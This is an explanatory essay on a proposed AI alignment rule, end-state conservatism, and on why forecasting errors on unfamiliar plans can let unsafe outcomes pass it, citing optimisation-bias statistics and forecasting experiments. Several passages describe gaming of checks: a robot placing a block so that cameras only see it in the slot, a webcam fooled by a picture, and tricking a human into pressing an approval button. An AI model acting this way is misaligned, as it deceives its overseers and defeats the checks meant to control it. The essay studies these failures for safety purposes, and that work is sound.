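# Forecasting the outcomes of unfamiliar plans: the weak point of AI goals that accept only familiar end states

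## What end-state conservatism checks, and what it has to predict

End-state conservatism is a proposed limit on the goals of AI systems. A system under this rule may use any method, even one nobody has tried, as long as the final result closely resembles results that people have already approved. The proposal comes from AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what their designers intend. It suits systems that carry out one bounded task at a time better than systems with open-ended aims. The rule is attractive because it excludes bizarre results while leaving room for ingenuity. The difficulty is that a system that screens plans before acting must rely on predictions of their results.

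### Narrow concepts

The idea underlying end-state conservatism is the conservative concept, a learned category drawn simply and narrowly around its positive examples so that unusual cases fall outside it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, set out the idea on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives an example in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in a category, while 4, 14 and 28 are not. The simplest rule that fits is "all odd numbers", but it also admits −1 and 9 to the power 999, which have little in common with the examples apart from being odd. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" fits equally well and admits only nine numbers. "All primes between 3 and 19" admits only seven, but is slightly more complicated. A list of the four examples is narrower still, but it isn't simple, and a system that learned it could never accept anything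 new.

How narrowly a rule is drawn matters little for a system that only sorts the things it comes across, since most of them will be ordinary. But a system that makes things to satisfy a rule searches everything the rule covers, including the edge cases. One very early alignment proposal was to give an AI smiling faces as examples of the outcomes it should bring about. Yudkowsky objected that the simplest rule separating smiles from other things may also cover microscopic smile-shaped clusters of molecules, and that a given amount of matter yields far more of those than of smiling people. Taylor et al. (2016), with Yudkowsky as a co-author, trace the problem to training sets, which seldom contain many of the strange edge cases that are the most important negative examples for an optimiser.

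The burrito problem is a more everyday version. An AI has to make a real burrito that people can safely eat, not just something that looks like one. The designer shows it five burritos as positive examples and five other things as negative examples. If none of the negative examples contains botulinum toxin, the simplest rule that fits the examples need not exclude the toxin, and a lethal burrito can pass. The designer could add a burrito poisoned with botulinum to the negative examples, but the system might then still allow ricin, and after a ricin example it might still allow radioactive iodine. A narrow rule stays close to the five good burritos, which happened to contain no poison, so it excludes even poisons that nobody thought to list. It must still allow a sixth burrito that isn't molecularly identical to any of the five.

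Nobody knows precisely how to write such a rule. Taylor and her co-authors describe a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest concept of a screwdriver may include absurdly tiny ones, while the smallest possible concept contains only the 10,000 originals, which the system cannot reproduce exactly. The useful concept is somewhere between these two. They leave open whether "conservative concept" names a natural kind at all. One of their suggestions is to accept only instances that are positive under every plausible reading of the examples.

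Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that the idea needed separate work. In the discussion under Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, he argued that if some reliable procedure can judge burritos, a capable learner will find the concept "definitely a burrito" on its own, because producing definite burritos earns it high reward. Yudkowsky questioned whether maximising the probability of a positive verdict is the same as staying near the examples. A system that had seen fresh burritos approved and stale ones rejected might make burritos far "fresher" than any a kitchen has produced. Their dispute concerns how to obtain a narrow concept, whereas end-state conservatism assumes that the designer already has one and uses it to judge results.

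### Judging results and judging methods

Yudkowsky pairs the conservative concept with conservative planning, which applies the same preference for the familiar to methods. A conservative planner buys ingredients and cooks them, even if it could assemble the burrito with molecular machinery. In a video game where all the human players walked, it would move a box by walking, even if it could fly. It could also flag unusual steps in a plan for a person to review. Steven Byrnes describes a related scheme in *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*. Each component of a plan has its own predicted reward, and the plan scores no better than its worst component, so one objectionable component is enough to rule out the plan.

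End-state conservatism keeps the conservative concept but drops conservative planning, most obviously because this makes the system more useful. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* attributes much of the value and danger of intelligence to the ability to think of a result and engineer a way to reach it. A system restricted to the ways people already cook will not discover a cheaper or cleaner way. If people care about the burrito rather than how it is made, a ban on new methods sacrifices much of the system's usefulness for protection that checking the burrito might provide anyway.

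People can also judge many results without being able to follow how they were produced. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a system that protects a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and actuators. Many of its action sequences are too complicated for any human to check step by step, but a human can still look at the predicted video of the room and say whether the diamond appears to be there.

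Ignoring methods can allow harm even when every prediction is right, since a plan can produce a perfect burrito but burn down the kitchen in the process. The designer can count the kitchen as part of the result. But the more of the world the result includes, the less any new result will resemble an approved one, and the rule starts to forbid new methods after all. The designer has to choose how much to include, and the system has to predict all of it.

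### The check in symbols

Four symbols are enough to state the rule.

| Symbol | Meaning | Available before acting? |
|---|---|---|
| a | a plan, that is, a sequence of actions | yes |
| T(a) | the real outcome of carrying out a | no |
| f(a) | the forecast outcome of a | yes |
| C | the acceptance set: all outcomes that the conservative concept counts as familiar | yes |

The designer wants T(a) to lie in C. Before acting, the system can test only whether f(a) lies in C.

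The test can work without an exact forecast. If the system forecasts a 300-gram burrito and the real one weighs 310 grams, both outcomes probably lie in C and the error is harmless. The designer needs T(a) to be in C whenever f(a) is, for every plan a that the system might choose. This is a weaker condition than f(a) = T(a). If the system rejects a plan that would have turned out well, it misses an opportunity but lets no unfamiliar outcome through.

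The forecast comes from a world model, the part of the system that predicts what will follow from a sequence of actions. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe its core as a rule that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. If g is that rule and s₀ is the present state, a plan of H actions gives s₁ = g(s₀, a₁), then s₂ = g(s₁, a₂), and so on until s_H, which is f(a). From the second step onward, each prediction starts from a predicted state instead of an observed one. One-step models are trained to be accurate on situations like those in their training data, and Chu and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee accuracy over many chained steps.

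The planner searches for plans and keeps those whose forecast outcomes score best. Chu and colleagues insist on separating it from the world model, which describes how things change, because failures in the two need different repairs. Similarly, if C admits poisoned burritos, the goal is at fault. But if C excludes them and the world model forecasts a wholesome burrito where a poisoned one will appear, the fault lies in f, and narrowing C further around wholesome burritos will not fix it.

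Some robot planners already work in roughly this way on a small scale. In the method described in *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026), an encoder turns a picture of the goal into a list of numbers, z_g. For each candidate plan, the world model predicts the corresponding list for the final scene, ẑ_T, and the planner scores the plan by the squared distance ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖². The planner searches with the cross-entropy method, which draws many candidate plans, keeps the best and draws new ones near them. It ranks plans only by this final distance, regardless of the route they take. Adding a cut-off would turn the score into an acceptance set C, containing every state within some chosen distance of the goal. Taylor and her co-authors sketched much the same objective ten years earlier, with a state scoring higher the closer its main features were to those of a known good state.

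*World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) also covers systems that use forecasts to reject candidate actions or filter them for safety, which is closer to the yes-or-no test on f(a). *Physical AI* (2026) observes that all such uses require a model that accurately captures how outcomes depend on actions.

Many planners reduce this dependence by checking the results as they go. The planner in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) carries out only the first action of its chosen plan, then observes the new state and plans again. This can correct a bad forecast if the error shows up in time and the actions already taken are reversible, but each new decision still depends on a forecast.

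The last term, out of distribution, means unlike the data a model learned from. It can apply to a plan, a state along the way or an outcome without applying to the other two. An unfamiliar plan can have a familiar outcome, or the reverse if a familiar plan goes wrong. The acceptance set tests only whether the forecast outcome is familiar, so it can accept out-of-distribution plans, which end-state conservatism is meant to permit.

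### What the outcomes are made of

Yudkowsky rules out making C a set of camera images, although a system could compare these directly, because two burritos can look identical in a photograph when only one is poisonous. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* points out that a system whose goal is a certain pattern of pixels can meet it by holding a picture of a strawberry up to its own webcam. Christiano described a real case he had heard about from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her robot had learned to recognise success at a task, which he remembered as putting a block into a slot. It then placed the block where it looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot, although it was far away. He recalled that the researchers fixed this by giving the system information about the positions of the robot's joints.

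Yudkowsky's remedy is to define the concept by the causes of the sense data or, in his more careful wording, "(our model of) the causes". The parenthesis matters because the system never receives the physical burrito, only readings from which its world model infers what is there. The acceptance set is therefore a region in the world model's representation, and the check relies on that model twice, first to infer what the approved examples were and then to predict what the plan will produce. If the model cannot represent toxins, C cannot exclude them, however narrow C is.

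Taylor and her co-authors show how closely the two uses connect. They compare a state where there is a sandwich in the room with one where there is a printed photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera, a rock of the right weight on the scale, and a human who has been tricked into pressing the approval button. The immediate readings are the same in both states, but the system would see different things next if, for example, it moved the camera. They therefore propose describing states by the features that best predict future observations. Under that proposal, even the system's judgment that a state is "similar to an approved result" is only as good as its predictions.

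*Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a related problem. A predictor correctly forecasts what a camera will show, but the video leaves out facts that the predictor has in some sense inferred, such as tampering with the camera. End-state conservatism also faces the possibility that the world model has not inferred the relevant fact at all.

### A new way to make an ordinary burrito

Suppose a restaurant asks a system for a cheaper way to make its usual burrito. The system's world model learned from kitchens that stew, fry and bake. The planner proposes to vacuum-seal the filling in bags, cook it for a long time at 60 °C, store the bags and fill the tortillas to order. This technique, called sous vide, already exists and has become popular. *Microbial Food Safety of Sous Vide Cooking Processes of Chicken and Eggs* describes it as sealed, slow cooking, usually below 80 °C, whereas stewing runs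 close to 100 °C. The world model forecasts a tortilla around a tender filling, with the familiar look and taste. The plan is out of distribution for this model, but its forecast outcome, f(a), is well inside C.

Whether T(a) does too depends on details that stewed fillings are a poor guide to. According to *Genomes, neurotoxins and biology of Clostridium botulinum Group I and Group II*, preventing foodborne botulism depends partly on identifying the right control measures whenever producers introduce or change a processing technology. *Molecular Typing of Clostridium botulinum Isolated from Chili Pepper Preserves*, which investigates an Italian outbreak, notes that contamination often goes unnoticed because the bacteria do not always produce a bad smell or visible bubbles. A kitchen with suitable controls can use the new process and serve a good burrito. But a world model whose data include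 only toxin-free fillings may forecast another toxin-free filling whether or not those controls are in place. If it makes that forecast when the controls are missing, the system commits a false acceptance, meaning it approves a plan whose forecast outcome lies in C but whose real outcome does not.

Something similar has happened without AI. L-tryptophan is an amino acid taken as a dietary supplement. *Simultaneous determination of l-tryptophan impurities in meat products* recounts that a change in the manufacturing process led to contamination, which reports have linked to eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome, a rare disease that inflames the muscles, skin and lungs. The intended product was still the same familiar substance, so a check on the intended product would have passed it. A check on methods would at least have flagged the change of process, because that change was part of the plan and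 did not have to be predicted.

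## The argument: when forecasting errors defeat a narrow goal

End-state conservatism drops the check on methods, so its safety rests on the forecast. The case against trusting that forecast has four premises:

1. Before acting, the system can apply its test only to the forecast outcome f(a), because the real outcome T(a) doesn't exist yet.
2. The rule lets the system choose plans unlike any in its world model's data, and much of its usefulness comes from doing so.
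3. World models make more mistakes about such plans than about familiar ones.
4. A substantial share of the mistaken forecasts land inside the acceptance set C, and the planner acts on some of them.

If all four hold, the system will carry out plans that pass the test and end outside C, however carefully the designer drew C.

### Where the premises come from

Arbital nearly states that the test applies to forecasts. It suggests that a system could flag "expected non-conservative instances of goal achievements" and refer them to a user before acting, and a system can only expect what its world model predicts. The rule itself allows unfamiliar plans, so that point needs no source.

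Control engineers have long known that models predict less accurately in situations their data don't cover. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) describes how this usually leads to a bad controller. An engineer collects data while an expert flies a helicopter, fits a model to the data, and computes a controller from the model. The model fits the data well, but the new controller flies differently from the expert, enters states that the data hardly cover, and performs badly there.

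Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in *When to Trust Your Model*. They trained a world model on data from one policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and then tested it without retraining on policies that differed more and more from the original. The model's error rose as the policies became more different, but it rose more slowly when the model had been trained on more data.

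The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes parts of the remaining premise. It notes that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable, and that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. In its hypothetical example, a robot's world model loses track of an obstacle hidden from view and predicts a clear path, which the planner then selects.

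None of these works combines the four premises into an argument about narrow goals. Yudkowsky doesn't make this argument either, although he supplied the idea of a narrow goal. On Arbital, he worries that strong optimisation will find something dangerous that actually falls inside the boundary. In that case, the forecast is correct and the flaw is in C.

*Goodhart's Curse*, an article about a term Yudkowsky coined, comes closer. It argues that a powerful agent maximising an imperfect measure of human values will tend to find the places where the measure is too high. But the article is mainly about mistakes in defining the values. It says an AI's own learning should remove many of the cases where the AI has misestimated the target it was given. It also recommends conservative goals and strategies as an indirect defence, because they keep the search out of a much larger space where errors are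 more likely. End-state conservatism restricts goals but not strategies, so it does not shrink the space of plans.

### Why a narrow target might screen out bad forecasts

One objection is that few mistaken forecasts would land in C. A narrow C covers a tiny part of the space of possible outcomes, so a mistaken forecast that could fall anywhere would rarely fall in C. A world model that had never encountered sous vide might forecast soup or charcoal, and the system would reject the plan. On this view, ignorance makes the system too cautious but not dangerous, and narrowing C makes it even safer.

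Suppose a planner proposes 1,000 unfamiliar plans, of which 100 are good, meaning they would actually end in C. The world model forecasts the right outcome for 80% of the good plans and 80% of the bad ones. The system therefore correctly accepts 80 good plans and correctly rejects 720 bad ones. The forecasts for the other 20 good plans and 180 bad plans are wrong.

If 1% of the wrong forecasts land in C, the system also accepts 1.8 of the bad plans and 0.2 of the good ones. The system can accept a good plan on a wrong forecast if the model predicts a different but still acceptable burrito. It accepts about 82 plans in total, and 2% of them are bad. If half of the wrong forecasts land in C, it accepts 180 plans, and half of them are bad.

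| Wrong forecasts that land in C | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | Bad share of accepted plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80.2 | 1.8 | 2% |
| 10% | 82 | 18 | 18% |
| 50% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

In general, let b be the share of plans that really end in C, r the share of forecasts that are right, and q the share of wrong forecasts that land in C. The bad share of accepted plans is then

(1 − b)(1 − r)q / [br + (1 − r)q].

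The world model is 80% accurate in every row of the table. A designer who knows only that figure can't tell whether 2% or 50% of the accepted plans will go wrong, because that share depends on q, which ordinary accuracy tests don't measure.

So the objection is right about scattered errors, but only if they are scattered much more widely than the real outcomes are. In the middle row, wrong forecasts land in C 10% of the time, as often as real outcomes do. A model could produce that row just by mixing plans up, forecasting for one plan what would really follow from another. Nearly a fifth of the accepted plans would then be bad.

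The approach also depends on good plans being reasonably common. If only 10 of the 1,000 plans would really end in C and 1% of wrong forecasts land there, the system accepts about 10 plans, of which 2 are bad. This matters especially for narrow goals, because fewer plans usually end in a narrower C.

Still, a bad share of 2% might be tolerable for many tasks. The argument shows that a narrow goal fails badly only if the errors are biased towards familiar outcomes or the search for plans selects the errors that land in C.

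### Errors that lean towards familiar outcomes

Some learned models, given an unfamiliar input, predict something typical of their training data. This reversion to familiar outcomes would be a particular problem for end-state conservatism, because the designer defines C to include approved results, and those usually come from the same ordinary world as the model's data. Given an unfamiliar cooking plan, such a model will often forecast an ordinary burrito, which the test accepts.

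For example, the restaurant's world model had learned only from toxin-free fillings. If it forecasts a toxin-free filling for both safe and unsafe versions of sous vide, its mistakes all underestimate the danger.

The bias could also run the other way and lead the system to reject good plans. C contains only results that people approved, and the results most familiar to the world model may not be among them. If most of the kitchens in the data had produced spoiled food, a model that fell back on the typical case would forecast spoiled food, so the system would reject even good plans. The effect depends on what the model falls back on and how often, which experiments would need to determine.

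If wrong forecasts do lean towards C, narrowing C doesn't fix the problem. The model's fallback forecast is likely to be an average burrito, close to the centre of C, and narrowing C removes its edges first. Suppose that half of the wrong forecasts land in C, all of them at its centre, and that the designer narrows C until only 50 of the 1,000 plans end there. Of those 50 plans, 40 have correct forecasts and pass, and so do half of the 10 with wrong forecasts. Of the 950 plans that end outside the new C, 190 have wrong forecasts, and 95 of those pass.

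The system now accepts 140 plans instead of 180, and 95 of them (68%) are bad. Five of those 95 would have met the older, looser standard, but even by that standard 90 of the 140 (64%) are bad. Tightening C has made the accepted plans worse on average because the system now rejects good plans whose correct forecasts fell near the edge, while still accepting every bad plan whose wrong forecast fell at the centre.

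### Search that selects the errors

A small number of forecasting errors can also cause a large problem if the planner selects the plans they affect. Model exploitation is the selection of plans that score well because the world model is wrong about them. A planner that prefers high scores can do this without aiming to exploit errors.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the underlying statistical effect for business decisions. Suppose someone has to choose between two options that are worth the same. The estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the other, so each estimate is right on average. But the chooser takes the option with the higher estimate, and there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high. The chosen option's estimate is therefore 1 too high 75% of the time and 1 too low otherwise, which makes it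 0.5 too high on average.

The overestimate grows with the number of options. In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) works through Smith and Winkler's examples, in which all options are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The winning estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, and 1.54 with ten. He also proves that the average overestimate can never be negative when the individual estimates are unbiased. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate must be at least as large as the best option's, which is zero on average.

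Two things weaken the curse. If the errors all rise and fall together, as they might when every estimate relies on the same guess about oil reserves, the choice no longer favours overestimated options. And if one option really is much better than the others, the chooser will usually pick it because it is better. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures for this second effect, raising the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. When the values are three standard deviations apart, the disappointment nearly disappears.

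Unfamiliar plans resemble a harder version of the problem, in which some estimates are much noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example in which five actions are really worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Another five are really worth −$20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate in the second group will usually be far above $10, so a chooser who takes the highest estimate overall picks a losing action about nine times in ten. The actions worth $10 correspond to ways of cooking for which the world model has thousands of examples, and the others to methods for which its forecasts are little more than guesses.

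In the ten-action case, the optimiser does worse than someone who picks at random, losing about $17 compared with $5 on average. A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* pointed out that an optimiser who ends up disappointed may still do better than people who didn't optimise. That holds when the errors are of similar size, which they are not in this case.

A system with an acceptance set may not be maximising anything, since a plan either passes or fails, but forecasting errors can still mislead it. Marks (2013) describes a "satisficer's curse", a systematic overvaluation of options chosen because their estimates exceed a threshold. For example, suppose that plans' real scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that the estimates add independent errors with the same distribution, and that the system accepts any plan with an estimate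 above 1. The accepted plans will have an average estimate of 1.83 but an average real score of 0.92, which is below the threshold.

Most planners will also optimise something, such as cost, among the plans that pass. In the favourable row of the table, only about 2 of 82 accepted plans are bad. But if the restaurant's system carries out the cheapest accepted plan, and those 2 are cheap because they leave out refrigeration, the chance that it chooses a bad plan is close to 100%. This depends on cheaper plans being more dangerous, which won't always be true. In a kitchen it often would be, because safety controls cost money.

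Ross and Bagnell identified the same effect in learned control. If the data rarely cover some region, the model may badly underestimate the costs there, which can lead the planner to choose plans that go there. In one respect, search is a more worrying condition than reversion to familiar outcomes, because it can exploit errors even when they are scattered at random. A planner that examines enough plans will find some of the rare errors that land in C.

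### How small errors add up over a long plan

A designer might hope to avoid these questions by making the world model so accurate that few errors are left to select. One standard result somewhat supports this hope. It applies to a world model that forecasts a probability distribution over outcomes instead of a single outcome, so each plan has both a forecast probability and a real probability of ending in C.

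The result uses total variation distance as its measure of error. This is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any one event. Suppose that, from every state the plan might lead to, the model's distribution for the next state is within e of the real one. Let D_t be the distance between the forecast and real distributions of the state after t steps. Both start from the known present state, so D_0 = 0.

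Now take the real distribution after t − 1 steps, and apply the model's rule to it for a single step. The result is within e of the real distribution after t steps, because the model is off by at most e at each state. It is also within D_{t−1} of the forecast distribution after t steps, because applying the same rule to two distributions cannot move them further apart. Adding the two distances gives

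D_t ≤ D_{t−1} + e, and therefore D_H ≤ He.

"The plan ends in C" is a single event, so its forecast probability is off by at most H × e after H steps. If e is 0.01, the forecast can be off by up to 0.1 for a ten-step plan and 0.5 for a 50-step plan. Beyond 100 steps, the limit exceeds 1 and no longer constrains the error.

Lobel and Parr (2024) improve on this in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* by tracking how much the two distributions overlap. At least a fraction 1 − e of the overlap remains after each step, so the error after H steps is at most 1 − (1 − e)^H. For 50 steps and e = 0.01, the bound is about 0.395.

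Lobel and Parr prove that no better limit is possible without further assumptions, using an example similar to this one. Suppose a burrito takes 50 stages to prepare, each with a 1% risk of contamination that the model leaves out. The model forecasts a wholesome burrito with certainty, but the real probability is 0.99 to the power 50, or about 60%. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from their result that improvement has to come from how a model learns, not from cleverer analysis of the same errors.

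These limits hold for every plan whose steps satisfy the condition on e, including a plan that a search picked from millions. If a designer knew that e was tiny everywhere, neither search nor a bias towards the familiar could make a forecast badly wrong. If e were one in a million, the forecast probability for even a 1,000-step plan would be within 0.001 of the true probability.

### Why accuracy on familiar plans does not carry over

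The designer can't measure e everywhere, though. A test on held-out data measures the average error over the situations in the data, but the limit depends on the error over the situations the new plan will reach. Janner and colleagues make this distinction in their proofs. They note that a bound using the error under the new policy is hard to apply in practice, because training usually controls the error only on data from the old policy.

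A model's average error on past records can be much lower than its error on a particular plan. Suppose that a kitchen's records contain 100,000 cooking steps, of which 100 involve sealed bags, and that the model is completely wrong about those 100 and perfect on the rest. Its average error is only 0.001, but its error is 1 at every step of a plan made up of sealed-bag steps. If the records contain no sealed bags, the average error is zero and the plan's error can still be 1.

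Ross and Bagnell express this as a mismatch factor, the largest ratio between how often the new policy reaches a situation and how often the data contain it. Their guarantee multiplies the model's measured error by this factor, which is 1,000 for a plan consisting only of sealed-bag steps. If the new policy reaches situations that never occur in the data, the factor has no upper limit. They prove that the guarantee is tight, so in the worst case the error really is multiplied by this factor.

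Janner and colleagues try instead to extend the bound from the old policy to the new one by adding a penalty that grows with the difference between them. For a plan that the old policy would never have chosen, the difference is as large as it can be and the bound becomes useless. Even for modest changes, the bound is so pessimistic that following it literally would mean not using the world model at all. They made progress by measuring how quickly the model's error grew as the policy changed, and then using the model only for short stretches that began from real states. A designer can use that measurement to learn about policies near the old one, but it is little help with a method of cooking that nobody in the data has tried.

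Ross and Bagnell propose a more direct remedy and test it on a simulated helicopter. They run the new policy, add the results to the data, refit the model, compute another policy and repeat. This steadily replaces guesses about new situations with observations. For end-state conservatism, however, it means carrying out a plan before its forecast can be trusted. A restaurant could do that in a test kitchen and throw the food away, but a plan with irreversible effects can't be tried out this way, and checking before acting matters most for such plans.

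### A learner that only does what it is sure of

Christiano's (2016) reply to Yudkowsky in an Arbital comment suggests a different solution. He argues that a learner rewarded for definite burritos will aim for them without extra work on narrow concepts. He limits this claim to cases where people can run a procedure that identifies burritos. The only remaining worry is then that the AI will make mistakes, and he thinks designers can largely leave the learning algorithm to avoid them. He feels hopeless about the alternative, in which the designer just hopes that the AI will extend the concept to new cases as people would.

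A wrong forecast is this kind of mistake, so the reply also applies to unfamiliar plans. A system that scores badly whenever the food it makes turns out not to be a burrito should prefer plans whose results it is sure of. It would avoid cooking sous vide until it understood the method. Designers would not have to add a rule about familiar methods, because the reward would already make the system cautious.

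The reward creates the right incentive. Suppose a good burrito earns 1 point, a poisonous one loses 49 and doing nothing earns 0. Acting is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 98%, and a learner that knew its chances would hold back whenever they were lower. But the reward can't supply that knowledge. The learner has to rely on its own confidence, so the reply works only if that confidence is calibrated on unfamiliar plans. That is, about 99% of the unfamiliar plans it gives a 99% chance of success must succeed.

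Good calibration on practised plans doesn't ensure that the learner will forecast unfamiliar ones well. If it gives each of 1,000 plans a 99% chance of success and 990 succeed, its confidence is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. But the ten that fail could be the only unfamiliar plans in the set. A planner looking for a plan that uses fewer resources than the usual one would then be choosing from those ten. Training would not have corrected the learner's overconfidence about them, because the reward penalises overconfidence only about plans whose results the learner has seen.

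Christiano proposes improving the judgments by having the judge evaluate only 1% of the burritos, so that it can spend 50 times as much effort on each as the system spent on making it. This would help with burritos that are hard to assess. But a judge that examines finished burritos comes too late to stop the first bad one, and a judge that examines forecasts will approve a poisonous burrito if the forecast wrongly shows it to be wholesome.

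Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse has the same requirement. They advise the chooser to combine each estimate with prior expectations, giving noisier estimates less weight. In the ten-action case, suppose the chooser knows that actions are worth −$5 on average, with a standard deviation of $15. An estimate of $96 from the noisy group then shrinks to about −$3, while an estimate of $12 from the precise group barely changes, and the chooser picks a good action. But if the chooser wrongly believes that the noisy estimates are as precise as the others, the $96 shrinks only to $94 and the chooser picks the bad action. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities used in this method are supposed to come from. *Goodhart's Curse* adds that a wide enough search will find any large flaws in the estimates of uncertainty, just as it finds flaws in the estimates of value.

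Taylor and her co-authors discuss "knows what it knows" learning, in which the learner keeps every hypothesis that still looks plausible and answers only when they all give the same answer. Otherwise it flags the case as ambiguous and refers it to a person. This method is guaranteed to make no critical errors and to refer only a limited number of cases, but only under demanding conditions. One of the hypotheses has to be well calibrated on every case, and efficient methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses. If the restaurant's plausible world models have all learned from the same toxin-free kitchens, they may all predict that the sealed bags are safe.

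Even a successful version of Christiano's learner could lose the main attraction of end-state conservatism, which is the freedom to use unfamiliar plans. If it correctly doubted its forecasts for every unfamiliar plan, it would keep stewing and frying, and would in effect be a conservative planner. To cook sous vide safely, it would need well-founded confidence in the plan with proper temperature controls and doubt about the same plan without them.

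## Experiments on forecasters: what models predict for unfamiliar inputs

The danger of a wrong forecast depends on which outcome it predicts. Several research groups have recorded what learned models predict when their inputs stop resembling their training data and no planner is searching for mistakes. None of the groups gave its model an acceptance set, so none measured q, the share of wrong forecasts that land in C. But their results help to show whether q is likely to be large or small. It would be small if errors scattered widely.

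### Falling back on the best constant guess

Machine-learning researchers have mostly expected neural networks to behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more regular pattern. They define the "optimal constant solution" as the answer that would give the lowest average error over the training data if a network had to give the same answer to every input. For a network that predicts a number and is trained to minimize squared error, this is the mean of the training answers. For one that assigns probabilities to labels, it is each label's frequency in the training data.

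"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" (Kang et al., 2023) reports experiments on image and text networks trained on eight datasets. The networks were tested on inputs increasingly unlike their training data, such as photographs with added noise, or sketches of objects they had seen only in photographs. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs moved closer to the optimal constant solution, which is the single output that would minimize average training loss if the network ignored its input.

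The researchers explain this by how a network processes its input. Each layer multiplies the incoming signal by learned weights and adds a learned constant. The weights respond strongly to patterns that were common in training and weakly to others, so the signal from an unfamiliar input shrinks as it passes through the layers, and the constants come to dominate the output. The researchers calculated what two trained networks would output if the signal vanished completely near the end of the network, and the result was close to the best constant guess.

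Suppose a restaurant's network predicts the probability that a dish is safe, and 99% of the dishes in its records were. For any strange enough cooking method, reversion would bring the prediction to about 99%, regardless of what the method was. In the earlier example, where serving a poisoned burrito lost 49 points, acting was worthwhile if the probability of safety was above 98%, so the system would go ahead. If only 90% of the recorded dishes had been safe, the prediction would be about 90% and the system would hold back.

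A designer can sometimes choose the prediction that a network falls back on for unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues set a task with ten kinds of image, in which a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining to answer earned nothing. They trained one network to predict the points for each option. Its best constant guess is −3.5 for every label (a one-in-ten chance of 1 point and a nine-in-ten chance of −4) and 0 for declining, so it declined more often as the images got noisier. An ordinary classifier did about as well on normal images but almost never declined, because declining was never the right answer in its training. By the same logic, a restaurant could add failed dishes to its records until the typical plan looked bad. That would work for a network that scores plans directly, but a world model that predicts physical outcomes has to learn which outcomes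 actually occur.

The pattern fails for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network, and the researchers leave open exactly when it is reliable. Their networks also made single predictions, whereas a world model feeds each prediction into the next.

### Storms that stop getting stronger

Weather models chain their predictions. FourCastNet, an AI model from Nvidia, takes the state of the global atmosphere in 20 variables, predicts its state six hours later, and uses that prediction as the input for the next one. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested how it forecasts storms stronger than any in its training data.

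Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. The researchers deleted every sample from the 1979 to 2015 weather records in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly removes cyclones of Category 3 and above. This removed a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on an equally small set of records that still included the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, then used them all to forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

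Hurricane Lee (2023) is a typical case. Its winds rose by 140 km/h in a day. Nearly all forecasts from the comparison copies predicted that the pressure would fall below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5, but about a day later than it did. The copies trained without strong cyclones all predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then recover slowly, and none of their forecasts went below 980 hPa in five days.

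Across all 20 storms, the result depended on when the forecast began. When it began a day before the storm passed 988 hPa, the starting conditions were ordinary and only the outcome was unfamiliar. The predicted storm strengthened for about a day, close to the limit of the training data, and barely strengthened after that. When the forecast began a day after the storm passed 988 hPa, the input itself was unfamiliar, and the model predicted that the storm would weaken.

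Suppose C contained only storms of Category 3 or weaker. All of these copies' forecasts for Lee would have passed, even though the real storm was far outside C. Sun and colleagues point out that nothing in such a forecast shows that it is wrong. Standard accuracy tests didn't reveal the problem either, because the copies trained without strong cyclones predicted global weather, cyclone paths and weaker storms as well as the others did.

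These forecasts fell back to the edge of the training data, not to the average. The previous section's warning about narrowing C applies when wrong forecasts land at the centre of C, but narrowing can help when they land near the edge. A designer who accepted only storms with pressures above 1,000 hPa would have rejected the bad forecasts for Lee, because 980 hPa is still a strong storm. That limit would also reject real storms between 988 and 1,000 hPa, which the model forecasts well.

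In the same study, the model could predict a familiar kind of storm in a new place, but not at a new strength. The researchers trained two more versions, deleting strong cyclones from only the western Pacific in one and only the North Atlantic in the other. These versions did predict that storms there would strengthen, often to well below 970 hPa, and for 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms they matched the model trained on all the data. Strong storms outside the tropics were no substitute for strong cyclones in training. They were in every version's training data and had equally low pressure, but they draw their energy from a different process.

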